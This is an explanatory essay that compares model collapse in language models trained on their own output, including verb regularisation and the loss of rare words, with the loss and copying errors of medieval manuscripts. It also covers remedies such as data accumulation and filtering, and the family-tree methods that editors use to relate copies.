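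Verbs show the loss most clearly. Guo and colleagues followed 200 English verbs, half of them irregular. At the start, 62% of the verb forms were regular, close to the 61% in human writing. After ten generations of Llama 2, the share was 87%, and irregular forms had declined by 42.7%. By the third generation, "wringed" was replacing the rare form "wrung". Errors with the common form "went", such as "He goed to the store", did not appear until the tenth. In 94% of cases, the invented forms appeared where a past tense belonged, so the models were applying a rule, not writing nonsense.

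The models could have produced "wringed" even if the previous generation's text never contained it. A model that only counted words would have lost "wrung" by chance and would never have written "wringed". These models had evidently learned the general rule that past tenses end in *-ed*, and they applied it where they had too little evidence left for the exception. This resembles trivialisation in copying by hand.

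Other languages changed in the same direction. The share of regular forms rose from 48% to 70% in German and from 71% to 91% in Turkish. The German past tense of "bake" went from the irregular *buk* to *backte*, as it largely has among German speakers.

A scribe who replaced a word with a more familiar one changed one place in one copy, but when a chain of models loses the form "wrung", the loss affects everything the later models write. The harder-reading rule, which takes the odder form to be the earlier one, would also mislead an editor here, because "wringed" looks odder to a modern reader but is the later form. The rule would mislead in the same way with the obsolete letters that GPT-4o added to Russian texts.

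Guo and colleagues also followed 50 English sentence constructions, divided into quarters from the rarest to the most common, and measured the variety within each quarter. After ten generations, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original variety and the most common quarter 88%. The number of different words fell by half, from 28,412 to 14,209.

The table shows how long different kinds of construction lasted on average. Guo and colleagues counted one as surviving while it kept more than half of its original variety.

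| Kind of construction | Example | Average last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | Rhetorical questions; "said the captain" after a quotation | 3.1 |
| Emphasis and topic | "It was the captain who spoke"; "The captain, he spoke" | 4.2 |
| Word forms | Passives and comparatives | 6.1 |
| Basic sentence patterns | "The captain saw the whale"; "The whale is white" | 8.7 |

Guo and colleagues suggest two reasons for this order. Constructions that are rare in the corpus are easier to lose, and language models are better at grammatical form than at choosing a construction to suit the situation. The two reasons are hard to separate because constructions that depend on the situation also tend to be rare. Frequency accounts for about half of the variation in how long a construction lasted (a correlation of 0.73). The second reason could explain some of the rest, but the correlation doesn't show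 that it does.

Some of the loss also comes from how the models generated text. By default, the program excluded the least likely tokens, which made up about the last 5% of the probability, and a temperature of 0.8 further favoured likely ones. Guo and colleagues found that the share of regular verb forms rose from 62% to 92% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 81% at 1.0. The share rose substantially at every setting, so lower temperatures sped up regularisation but weren't its only cause.

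For the first few generations, the text even seemed to improve in one respect. Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Their score for this rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The score also rose at first when they started from artificial text that was already completely regular, so the rise wasn't just due to removing inconsistencies in human writing. A developer who checked only an early generation might take the higher score for progress.

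### Lost manuscripts and lost works

Medieval literature suffered a comparable loss, but scholars can't count what is gone. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimated the loss of heroic and chivalric stories, including the romances of King Arthur, in six languages. It applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, counting each work as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting.

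The method uses the number of works that barely survived to estimate how many were lost. Of the 799 known works, 326 exist in a single manuscript and 143 in exactly two. If so many works have only one copy left, many others have probably lost their last. The estimated number of lost works is the square of the number with one manuscript divided by twice the number with two, or 326² / (2 × 143), which is about 372. There were therefore an estimated 1,170 works originally, of which 68% survive. An extension of the method estimates that there were about 40,600 manuscripts, of which 3,648, or 9%, survive. The method gives a minimum, so the true losses may be greater.

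| Language | Works known today | Known from one manuscript only | Works that survive (estimate) | Manuscripts that survive (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 81% | 19.2% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 79% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 77% | 16.9% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 54% | 5.4% |
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 49% | 7.5% |
| English | 69 | 42 | 39% | 4.9% |

Nine in ten manuscripts were lost, but only about a third of the works, because many works had several copies. The arithmetic is the same as for words. If each manuscript independently had a 9% chance of surviving, a work with one copy would survive 9% of the time, a work with ten copies 61% and a work with thirty 94%. In reality, survival wasn't independent, since a fire could destroy a whole library.

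Kestemont and colleagues also conclude that an even spread of copies across works protected a literature against losses. French literature has the most surviving manuscripts, 1,473, but a large part of them belong to a few popular works, and many other works had very few copies from the start. Irish literature has only 449 manuscripts, but they are spread more evenly over its works, and far fewer of those works were lost. Word frequencies in ordinary text are extremely uneven, with a few words making up much of any page and thousands occurring once or twice. A training chain can therefore lose four-fifths of its rare words while most of the running text still consists of familiar ones.

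Other models of manuscript survival give higher losses. Camps and Randon-Furling (2022), in *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts*, simulated manuscripts being copied and destroyed at random and compared the resulting family trees with those that editors have drawn. They estimated that 22% of Old French epics and 1% of their manuscripts survive, far below the estimate for French stories in general. Losses also depend heavily on the kind of book. Among early Venetian printed editions for which scholars know the print run, they range from 73% for a collection of church law on parchment to 99.3% for popular chivalric tales.

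Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, object that the ecological method treats manuscripts from very different dates as equivalent, although copying and destruction went on together for centuries. Their simulation covers 250 years of copying and destruction, followed by 250 years of destruction alone. For French chivalric literature, it gives losses of up to 60% of works and 99% of manuscripts, which they consider consistent with the ecological estimates. They also found that chance didn't fully explain the pattern of survival. Taste or fashion could lead people to copy one work rather than another, much as a model's bias towards certain outputs adds to random drift.

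In both manuscripts and training chains, whether an item survives depends mainly on how many copies of it exist, and it cannot be recovered once the last copy is lost. The surviving items also don't show what is missing. Readers of the 69 known English works could not tell from them that more than a hundred others had probably existed, and readers of a model's fluent prose could not tell which words it no longer uses.

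A manuscript could survive long after people stopped copying it, and Poggio needed only one such manuscript to put Lucretius back into circulation. In Le's all-synthetic chains, each new corpus replaced the one before, so if a sample missed a word, later models had no older text from which to recover it.

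## Do old text, fresh text and filters stop the loss?

In most of the training chains described so far, each new corpus replaced the one before. Developers, however, still have the text they collected years ago, keep collecting more, and discard much of it before training. All three practices can slow the loss. Researchers disagree about whether they slow it enough, partly because they use the term "model collapse" for different things.

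### How much new web text comes from models

The 35% figure for new pages covers only pages that state a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center says that just 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry such a date, and that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

Other estimates vary with what researchers count. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) draws on more than 5 million pages from 2019 to 2026. Almost a quarter of the pages from August 2026 had some AI text, compared with hardly any before 2022. Pew found 10% a month earlier, perhaps because it counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship, though the samples and detectors also differ. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites the firm Graphite, which found that AI-written articles had been about as common as human-written ones since November 2024. So models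 write roughly a third to a half of new pages, depending on the kind of page. All these figures are far below the 90% by 2026 that a Europol report predicted in 2022.

AI text is most common, and has grown fastest, on the pages least central to the web's network, and is rarest on the most central ones. A developer who favours well-connected pages should therefore pick up less AI text than its overall share of the web suggests.

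Developers also train on model-written text on purpose. For example, they have a model rewrite collected web pages as cleaner prose or as questions with answers. This adds a rewriting step before the training step. The model has a real page as its exemplar, so its text stays closer to what a person wrote than text sampled from a short prompt would. But the model can drop details, and in the rewriting experiments hedges such as "may" often disappeared.

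### Keeping the old text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping the old training text. They trained small models (9 to 125 million parameters) on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size to train the next model. The new stories replaced the old ones in one version of the experiment and were added to them in the other.

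The models' error on unseen stories rose along the chain when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Quantity alone didn't explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also gave a chain as much text as the accumulating one, all of it synthetic, and its error still rose, though more slowly.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each model estimates some quantity from noisy examples, and the next model's examples come from that estimate, with new noise. Call the first model's expected squared error 1.

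- If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a full unit of error, so generation 10 has an error of 10.
- If the batches accumulate, the newest batch in generation 10 is only a tenth of the pool. Its noise moves the estimate a tenth as far, which adds a hundredth to the squared error.
- If all the examples come from the latest model but there are ten batches of them, the noise averages out somewhat and adds a tenth.

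The table adds these amounts up.

| Generation | New batch replaces old | All synthetic, but growing | Old and new accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The last column never passes 1.65 (π²/6), even though the original examples are only a hundredth of the pool by generation 100. The middle column grows slowly but without limit.

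The experiments support a narrower conclusion than this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the chains began with plain English that had few rare words to lose. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran chains of image models on photographs of faces, and the error rose even when the images accumulated, though much more slowly than when they didn't. The later models still drew men and women but no longer seemed to draw glasses and accessories, so keeping the old data protected common features better than rare ones.

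Accumulation also gives each generation a larger training pool than the last. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) kept the whole pool but trained each generation only on a sample of fixed size. Performance then declined slowly. According to the theoretical analysis in *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), accumulation can prevent collapse even as the human share shrinks towards zero, but only under certain standard assumptions. In artificial cases that violate these assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

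Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Web Dynamics* that keeping old text may also fail to stop models from becoming alike. They put 20 human posts about cryptocurrency, some hopeful and some gloomy, into a shared pool. In each round, three models from American, Chinese and French companies each read a random half of the pool, wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects and added it to the pool. After 60 rounds the three gave nearly identical answers, although every human post was still there, outnumbered nine to one by model posts. The experiment used a single question, and the models read the posts without training on them, so it is weak evidence about training chains.

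### How a small synthetic share can hurt

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier result with a similar kind of simple model. They mix real and synthetic examples in a fixed proportion. When the examples far outnumber the quantities that the model has to estimate, its error on real data is roughly:

**error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²**

- **σ²** is the amount of noise in the examples.
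- **d** is how many quantities the model has to estimate.
- **n** is the number of examples, real and synthetic together.
- **p** is the synthetic share.
- **c²** measures how far the pattern behind the synthetic examples is from the real one.

More examples shrink the first term but not the second. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100. With a synthetic share of 1%, the second term is 0.0001. At 10,000 examples the first term is 0.01, a hundred times larger, so the synthetic examples hardly matter. At a million examples the two terms are equal, and beyond that more data soon stops helping. With a synthetic share of 10%, the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples.

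Dohmatob and colleagues' warning that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse refers to this limit, and doesn't mean that a model trained on 1% synthetic data breaks down. Their test on language models also showed a milder effect than the theory describes. With moderate synthetic shares, models of GPT-2's size improved more slowly as their training text grew. The researchers predict from their theory that the improvement will eventually stop. Here too, a model (Mixtral) had written the "real" text, another set of children's stories.

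The formula also shows when synthetic data helps. With 1,000 real examples and the same σ² and d, the error is about 0.1. Adding 1,000 good synthetic examples, with c² at 0.01, cuts it to about 0.05. Adding 1,000 poor ones, with c² at 1, raises it to about 0.3.

The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error doesn't grow without limit along a chain if the old data stays. Dohmatob and colleagues found that a mixture ends up worse than the same amount of real data. An error that levels off at 1.64 times the first model's fits both findings, because it stops growing but stays above the error that the same amount of real data would give.

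### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of the dispute comes from differing definitions of model collapse. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers use the term when error rises catastrophically, others when it rises at all or grows without limit. Others use it when variety shrinks, rare content disappears, or models invent content with no basis in the original data.

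Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph of an image model's error, which had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the set-ups. They point out that the text on the internet remains available after a company trains a model. Training sets are growing, filters are improving, and synthetic text is added to human text instead of replacing it. Under these conditions, they expect no catastrophic rise in error, but they do expect models to lose some rare content, and say that nobody knows how much or how fast.

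Drayson and colleagues found some evidence that the set-up matters. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), they ran all-synthetic chains with two small models and varied how the program picked tokens. Over nine generations, SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13 to 89 with beam search, the method used in the 2024 experiment, but only to 15 with plain random sampling. GPT-2's rose from 29 to 78 with beam search and to 59 with random sampling, so the choice of method explains only part of its decline.

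Schaeffer and colleagues also argue, less persuasively, that drift would take trillions of generations to reduce a corpus of about a quadrillion tokens to a single repeated item. A quadrillion tokens is their estimate of all the text available for training. But that reduction is the last stage of drift, and words that occur only once or twice start to disappear in the first generation, however large the corpus is. The papers on the reassuring side also share authors, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between separate teams would. Schaeffer, for example, also worked on Gerstgrasser's and Kazdan's papers.

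### How much fresh text is enough

If rare content is the main thing at risk, average error is the wrong measure. Le counted rare words directly in chains of word trigram models. The table shows the Darwin chains after 12 generations, with perplexity on human text compared with the first model's.

| Training text in each generation | Rare words kept | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 20% | 7.7 |
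| 10% fresh | 49% | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 1.3 |
| Everything from all earlier generations | 100% | 1.3 |

The first tenth of fresh text helped the most. Each generation drew new sentences from the book, so a word lost in one generation could return in the next. The chain that kept all earlier text could not lose a word, because the original corpus stayed in the pool. Its perplexity still rose by about 30%, because the original made up a shrinking share of the training text.

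Le's chains with OPT-125m followed the same pattern. Perplexity on human text levelled off at 68 with 10% fresh text and at 52 with 50%, compared with 102 after ten generations of synthetic text alone.

Old text can't supply words that people started using after it was written. When Le's source of fresh text switched to entirely new sentences in every generation, the share of fresh text needed to keep 80% of the current rare words rose from about 30% to 45%. An archive is even less useful for facts that change, because it preserves the old answers.

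### Filters that prefer likely text

Developers could also try to make synthetic text safer by selecting the best of it. Ranking text by the model's own probabilities takes little compute and could help because garbled sentences tend to be improbable. Le tested this with OPT-125m. Each model wrote 8,000 blocks of text, and the next model trained on the 4,000 blocks to which its predecessor assigned the highest probability.

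After ten generations, the filtered chain had kept 5% of its rare words. A chain that kept a random half of the blocks (4,000) still had 57%, about the same as a chain with no filter (59%). The filtered chain's text was also far more repetitive, with 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 for the random-half chain.

Le tried more filters on the trigram models. In each generation, the model wrote twice as much text as the next model needed, and the filter kept half. These are the results for Darwin after 12 generations.

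| Filter | Rare words kept | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20% | 7.7 |
| A random half | 20% | 7.7 |
| The text that the model itself finds likeliest | 24% | 7.9 |
| The text that a model of human writing finds likeliest | 2% | 11.2 |
| The text whose word sequences best match human writing | 3% | 107.5 |
| The text with the most rare words | 56% | 12.3 |

Filtering by the model's own probabilities made little difference here. Le suggests that a trigram model ranks whole sentences less sharply than a neural network does. The two filters based on human writing did the most damage. Sentences that closely resemble ordinary human writing consist mostly of common words, so selecting them in every generation removes everything else.

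Favouring rare words had the opposite fault. It kept nearly three times as many of them as using no filter, but the models became worse at predicting human text. A sentence from a trigram model can be full of rare words because it is a good sentence about an unusual subject, or because the model strung unusual words together at random. The filter scores both highly, so it keeps rare words, as Le puts it, "by keeping the errors around them".

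An editor choosing between readings weighs how likely the author was to write each one against the errors copyists tend to make. A filter that rewards rare text leaves out the author, as does an editor who applies the harder-reading rule to nonsense, such as the gibberish in the oldest Seneca manuscript. A filter that rewards likely text ignores copyists' habits. Like an editor who always prints the easier reading, it continues the loss of unusual wording that copying began.

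### Filters that test the text

Guo and colleagues used a filter that depends less on how ordinary a passage looks. In their Llama 2 chains, a larger version of the same model scored every passage on whether a reader could find the answers to questions in it, whether its statements agreed with each other, and whether a summary could keep its meaning. The next model trained on the highest-scoring 70%. Other chains kept a random 70% or everything.

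The quality filter preserved the link between meaning and sentence structure. Guo and colleagues' score for this link started at 0.41 and fell to 0.31 after ten generations without a filter. It ended at 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. Discarding text at random therefore had almost no effect, as in Le's experiments.

The quality filter slowed the loss of irregular verbs but didn't stop it. After ten generations, 71% of the verb forms were regular, compared with 87% without a filter. A passage containing "wringed" can still make sense and answer questions, so tests of this kind are unlikely to reject it.

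Le argues that a filter's most important feature is the source of its information. Comparing text with other text shows a developer only what is usual, while checking it against the world adds new information, as when developers train a model on its own reasoning only if that reasoning reaches a verified answer. Le did not test such filters and relies on other researchers' results for them. Guo and colleagues' tests fall in between, because a passage can be clear and consistent but still false.

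Editors value outside information for the same reason. Politian restored the Chalybes to Catullus from a Greek poem, which Latin copyists had not touched.

### Weighting text by its probable origin

Developers usually don't know which pages a model wrote. Drayson and colleagues trained a detector to estimate this, then used its estimates to decide how often each text appeared in the training set, rather than deleting suspicious text outright. If the detector gives a text a probability q of being machine-written, the text's chance of selection is proportional to (1 − q)^b, where b is a number they adjust.

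Suppose the detector gives one text a probability q of 0.2 and another 0.8. The values of 1 − q are 0.8 and 0.2, so the program is four times as likely to pick the first text when b is 1, and 16 times as likely when b is 2. The program drew 1.5 times as many texts as the pool held, using each text at most ten times.

In pools of half human and half synthetic text, only the unweighted chains got worse. Weighting helped most where the synthetic text was worst. After nine generations, it had lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 26% when the synthetic text came from plain random sampling, but by about 4% when that text was sampled from the 50 most likely tokens at each step. The gain for SmolLM2 was 1.5% to 2.5%.

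The weighted chains even did better than chains trained only on the human texts. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. That may be true, but the weighted training sets were about three times as large, counting repeats, so some of the gain could come from extra training.

This method avoids the trouble with Le's filters because its detector learned from examples of both human and machine writing. The detector estimates which of the two a text resembles more, which is closer to the editor's full calculation, whereas a rarity filter only checks whether the text is unusual. The method also depends on the detector's accuracy. Given one human text and one machine text, the detector ranked them correctly 99% of the time on familiar kinds of writing and 94% of the time on new subjects and an unfamiliar model, GPT-4. Drayson and colleagues tested the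 method only on models with 117 and 360 million parameters, whose output is probably much easier to recognise than that of current systems.

### Are older copies cleaner?

A simpler approach is to set aside text that people wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading companies have already collected such text. It could serve as a reserve, like the old manuscript of Lucretius that Poggio found. A digital archive has one advantage over a manuscript, since a computer can copy it exactly for every new model to train on.

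But editors learned long ago not to equate age with quality. The Italian classicist Giorgio Pasquali made the point in 1934 with the phrase *recentiores non deteriores*, which means that later manuscripts are not necessarily worse. A manuscript's quality depends on how many times people copied the text, and how carefully, between the author and the surviving book. A fifteenth-century manuscript copied directly from a good ninth-century book, now lost, may be more accurate than an eleventh-century manuscript that is the tenth copy in a careless line. In Seneca's satire, for example, the gibberish is in the oldest of the main manuscripts and the correct words are in the younger ones.

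Under Pasquali's principle, an editor has to examine a copy before rejecting it. The principle doesn't imply that later copies are better on average. By the same reasoning, a single date is a poor test of the quality of web text.

Text from before late 2022 has its own flaws, including spam, automatic translations, pages copied from other pages and faulty scans of old books. Its age is also hard to confirm, because most pages don't state a date and a page dated 2015 may contain newer text. A crawl stored in 2021 is safer evidence of a text's age, because nobody can have added to that copy since.

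Conversely, a page from 2026 may contain a careful new transcription of a medieval charter, or the only report of something that happened last week. A developer who kept only old text would lose both. The date is still a rough guide to whether a chatbot wrote a text, since almost no web text before 2022 came from chatbots, but an early date doesn't mean the text is accurate.

### Who will write the fresh text?

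Most of these remedies need people to keep finding things out and writing them down. Le uses a mathematical model and simulations of it to study whether people will do so once asking a language model is easier. Le did not test the results with trained language models or real users.

This model has many facts, each of which changes with probability u between one release of a language model and the next. Some people find out the facts they need for themselves. They are always right, but at a cost, c, measured as a fraction of what a right answer is worth. Others ask the language model at no cost and are right as often as it is. Everyone writes down what they believe, and the next language model trains on it. Over time, people switch to whichever method has had the higher payoff.

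Suppose the effort of finding something out reduces a person's payoff from 1 to 0.7. Asking the language model is then better as long as it is right more than 70% of the time. But as more people ask, fewer write anything new, and the next language model is less accurate. When accuracy falls below 70%, people go back to finding out for themselves. Accuracy therefore settles at 70%, or in general at 1 − c, where c is the reduction in payoff. If copying loses nothing, the share of fresh text at that point is u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u)).

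With u at 0.05, this is about 12%. Out of 1,000 facts, 123 come from people who found out. The other 877 come from the previous language model, which had 70% of them right, or 614, so the training text has 737 correct facts. By the time anyone asks about them, 5% have changed, which leaves 700 correct.

The average person ends up with 0.7, the same as everyone had before the language model existed. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described this paradox in 1988 for people who copy one another. Copying spreads because it takes little effort, until the population is no better off than one that never copied.

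More people have to find things out for themselves when models publish text directly. About 17% do if this text makes up 30% of the training text, and about 31% do if it makes up 60%. A language model that always repeats the majority view needs 32% fresh text instead of 12%, because it keeps giving an old answer until the new one outnumbers it.

The paradox depends on everyone having the same cost of finding out. When Le spread the costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, with 30% of the text coming directly from models, the language model's accuracy settled at 81% and the average payoff at 0.84. The gains went to the people with the highest costs.

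Checking helps more. If checking an answer lowers a person's payoff by 0.05, and people work out the answer themselves only when it is wrong, the average payoff rises to 0.93. What they write is then correct, so the next language model also improves. In Le's model this arrangement is stable as long as checking lowers the payoff by less than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 here. Le concludes that tools for easily checking an answer against its source would protect the training text of later models as well as the person asking.

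## How do editors use shared mistakes to work out which copy came from which?

When a text survives only in copies that disagree, editors use the mistakes to work out how the copies are related. They draw a stemma, a family tree of the copies, and use it to judge which readings are oldest.

This is the *common-error method*, still called Lachmann's method by convention, after the German scholar Karl Lachmann (1793–1851). Giovanni Palumbo explains in Roelli's handbook that Lachmann contributed little to its main steps. In *LLM-Mining Pre-Stemmatological Philological Literature*, Hoenen (2025) traces the first printed stemma to an 1827 edition by Collin and Schlyter, who probably got the idea from family trees of Nordic nobles in one of their sources. The British Latinist Michael Reeve credits Gaston Paris with first grouping copies systematically by shared errors alone, in his 1872 edition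 of the *Life of Saint Alexis*. In 1927 the German classicist Paul Maas set out the method as a short system of rules.

### Why only mistakes count

If two copies share a mistake that two copyists are unlikely to have made independently, then one copy probably descends from the other, or both descend from a third that already had the mistake. Copies that share the correct wording need not be closely related, because each copyist may have reproduced what the author wrote.

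In Seneca's satire on Claudius, for example, two of the three main manuscripts share a mistake that the oldest lacks. Where Augustus asks what he should say about the murder of so many "and such" men (*ac talibus*), they have the senseless *actibus*. Paolo Chiesa concludes in Roelli's handbook that both descend from a lost copy that had this error. The two also share *nimium* ("very much") where Seneca wrote *mimum* ("mime"), but Chiesa gives this little weight, because two copyists could each have replaced the rare word with the common one.

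The odds calculation from the harder-reading rule also works here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copyist makes a certain mistake with probability 1/200. If two copies share a lost exemplar, only one copyist had to make the mistake, but otherwise two copyists had to, with probability 1/200 × 1/200. The shared mistake is therefore 200 times more likely if there was a lost exemplar. The factor is only 4 for a mistake that a quarter of copyists would make. It is almost exactly 1 for a correct reading that 199 out of 200 copyists would keep, so an editor learns almost nothing from finding it in both copies.

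### A family tree of four copies

Suppose a chronicle survives in four copies, and one of its sentences says that a monk called Hugh sold two barges. The table shows the seven places where the copies of that sentence differ, with the obvious mistakes in italics.

| Place | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the hard winter | *(missing)* | In the hard winter | In the hard winter |
| 2 | Prior Hugh | Prior Hugh | Abbot Hugh | Abbot Hugh |
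| 3 | sold both *badges* | sold both *badges* | sold both barges | sold both barges |
| 4 | to a *banner*, | to a *banner*, | to a tanner, | to a tanner, |
| 5 | who broke them up | who broke them up | who broke them up | who *woke* them up |
| 6 | for firewood | for firewood | for *fourteen* | for *fourteen* |
| 7 | *(missing)* | before Lent. | before Lent. | before Lent. |

An editor could reason as follows:

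1. A and B share two mistakes, "badges" and "banner". Two copyists would hardly make both separately, so A and B are related.
2. A isn't a copy of B, because A has "In the hard winter", which no copyist could have guessed from B. For the same reason, B isn't a copy of A, because B has "before Lent". Both must descend from a lost copy, which we can call X.
3. D has C's mistake, "fourteen", and adds one of its own, "woke". C has no mistake that D lacks. D is therefore probably a copy of C, and the editor sets it aside, since it can only repeat C or depart from it.
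4. X and C share no mistakes, so they represent two separate lines of descent.

Step 3 follows a rule that Maas formulated in 1937. One sentence is far too little text to apply it to, since C and D could also both come from a lost copy that C's copyist reproduced perfectly. Good copyists could copy long passages without a mistake. Paolo Trovato, in Roelli's handbook, describes Marchetti's study of five manuscripts of Dante's *Divine Comedy* and the copies made from them. These professional copyists added a significant new error only about once in 800 lines, or some 18 times in the whole poem.

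Physical evidence can settle which manuscript was copied from which. A manuscript of Euripides known as L had a speck of straw stuck to a page, and the copyist of another manuscript, P, reproduced it as a punctuation mark. The straw came off in 1960, loosened by the heat of a scholar's lamp and a librarian's finger. The Italian scholar Politian traced misordered passages in most copies of two Latin works to surviving manuscripts with misplaced leaves. A copy is still useful if the manuscript it was made from has since lost pages.

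### Weighing copies instead of counting them

If editors simply counted the four copies, "fourteen" and "firewood" would tie at place 6, although D only repeats what is in C. If two more people had copied D, the nonsense reading "firewood" would win by four to two. Leaving D out fixes this, but "Prior" would then beat "Abbot" by two to one at place 2. A and B both repeat what was in X, so they count as only one line of descent, against one for C. Editors sum this up in the maxim that witnesses should be weighed and not counted.

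Editors can use the tree to settle some places without judging meaning. At place 1, A and C agree although they belong to different lines, so the words were almost certainly in their common source and B's copyist dropped them. The same reasoning restores "before Lent" at place 7. At places 3, 4 and 6 the two lines disagree, so editors choose the only reading that makes sense.

The tree can't show which reading is original at place 2. X had "Prior" and C has "Abbot", both are possible, and neither line of descent has priority. The editor has to rely on the author's habits, the harder-reading rule or outside evidence, such as a charter that gives Hugh's title. A third line of descent would usually settle the question, because two lines would then agree against one. Trovato cites Giovanni Orlandi's point that a text the author drew on can serve as this third line, as Callimachus's Greek did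 for Catullus.

This procedure is partly circular, because the editor has to make some judgements about the text to recognise mistakes, and then uses the tree built from those mistakes to judge the text. In his introduction, Roelli compares the work to a spiral, because each pass through the copies improves the editor's knowledge of the author, which improves the next set of judgements.

### The same mistake made twice

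An *independent identical error* is a mistake that two copyists make independently of each other. The Italian classicist Giorgio Pasquali drew attention to the problem in 1934. Eye-skip is especially likely to mislead editors, because a phrase that occurs twice on a page can lead different copyists to make the same mistake.

Maas's answer was to build the tree only from mistakes that two copyists were unlikely to make separately and that later copyists were unlikely to notice and correct. Such mistakes can be scarce, but in 1970 Alberto Vàrvaro, a specialist in medieval Romance texts, observed that a long series of weak shared errors is much less likely to be due to chance than a short one. In the terms used above, six errors with a factor of only 4 each would together favour a common source by about 4,000 to 1, provided the errors are unconnected. Two copyists who had learned the same spelling,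 for example, would agree on it hundreds of times even without a common source.

In *Testing stemmata against the evidence*, Jurczak (2026) used software to extract the variant readings printed in older critical editions and work out which groups of manuscripts they support. In the letters of Sidonius, a fifth-century writer from Gaul, one manuscript shares 308 departures from the printed text with one group of copies. The editor Friedrich Leo had paired it with a different manuscript because the two have the same gaps and the letters in the same order. Most of the 308 agreements are in spelling, so Leo's smaller body of evidence may well be better.

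### Copies with more than one exemplar

Contamination, where a copyist draws on more than one manuscript, is harder to deal with because a family tree assumes that each copy has one parent. Maas wrote that "no specific [cure] has yet been discovered against contamination". Chiesa describes the worst case, in which a careful copyist has two exemplars and, wherever one is wrong, follows the other. The copy may have no visible mistakes and look like the best witness, although it descends from manuscripts that the editor already has.

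Later scholars found partial solutions. In 1961 Cesare Segre distinguished copyists who picked readings from two exemplars throughout from those who switched exemplars partway. An editor can handle a switch by treating each stretch of the copy as a separate witness. According to work that Trovato cites, such switches affect more than 15% of the *Divine Comedy*'s manuscript tradition. They are also a reason to look for shared errors in all parts of a work, since a few striking ones in a single chapter show only where that chapter came from.

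Jacques Froger proposed in 1968 that editors assign a copy that mixes readings throughout to the group it agrees with most often. For a copy that agrees 15 times with one group and once with an incompatible group, he put the probability that it belongs to the first at 15/16, or 94%. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the percentage is only a share of the agreements, and one long shared gap can be stronger evidence than 15 shared spellings.

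Sometimes a manuscript has no clear main source. Theodor Mommsen's 1882 edition of the *Getica*, a sixth-century history of the Goths by Jordanes, divides the manuscripts into three groups and places one now in Milan in the first. Jurczak counted the substantive readings that this manuscript shares with only one group and found 22 for the first, 22 for the second and 34 for the third. Antonino Grillone's 2017 edition gives the Milan manuscript its own branch and treats it as contaminated.

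Editors can also draw a tree for part of a tradition. About forty later manuscripts of Seneca's satire survive, many of them contaminated, but the published trees are based mainly on the three old ones.

### Why do nearly all the trees have two branches?

The French medievalist Joseph Bédier raised the most famous objection to this method. In 1890 he edited the *Lai de l'Ombre*, a short Old French poem that survives in seven manuscripts, and divided them into two families. His teacher Gaston Paris thought there were three. Bédier later looked at 110 published stemmata of French works and found that 105 of them split into exactly two branches at the top.

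With three branches, the editor must usually accept the reading that two of them share, but with only two, the editor can choose whenever they disagree. Bédier suspected that editors unconsciously wanted this freedom and kept merging families until only two were left.

A more innocent explanation is that manuscripts were lost. Suppose an original had three lines of descent with 20, 5 and 3 copies, and each copy had a 90% chance of being lost. At least one copy would survive from the largest line 88% of the time, from the middle line 41% and from the smallest 27%. All three lines would survive only about 10% of the time. If only the largest survived, the editor's tree would start at a later fork within that line.

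In 2004, Vincenzo Guidi and Trovato tried this on a real family tree, the printed editions of Jacopo Sannazaro's *Arcadia*, whose relationships are known and which form three branches. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the editions. Losses of up to 30% changed little, but losses of 70% or more gave at least a 60% chance of ending up with two branches. Critics objected that printed books spread differently from manuscripts.

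Camps and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with simulations that copy and destroy manuscripts at random. They report that 70% to 83% of trees in modern counts have two branches, a lower share than Bédier found. According to Jurczak, 65% of the trees in one version of their simulation have two branches, compared with 77% of 117 trees that editors drew for Old French romances.

The loss of manuscripts doesn't seem to fully explain why so many trees have two branches. In two large series of Latin editions published between 1877 and 1920, Jurczak found that 90 of 94 trees with a clear top division had two branches. Three editors drew 70 of them, so the result partly reflects their habits.

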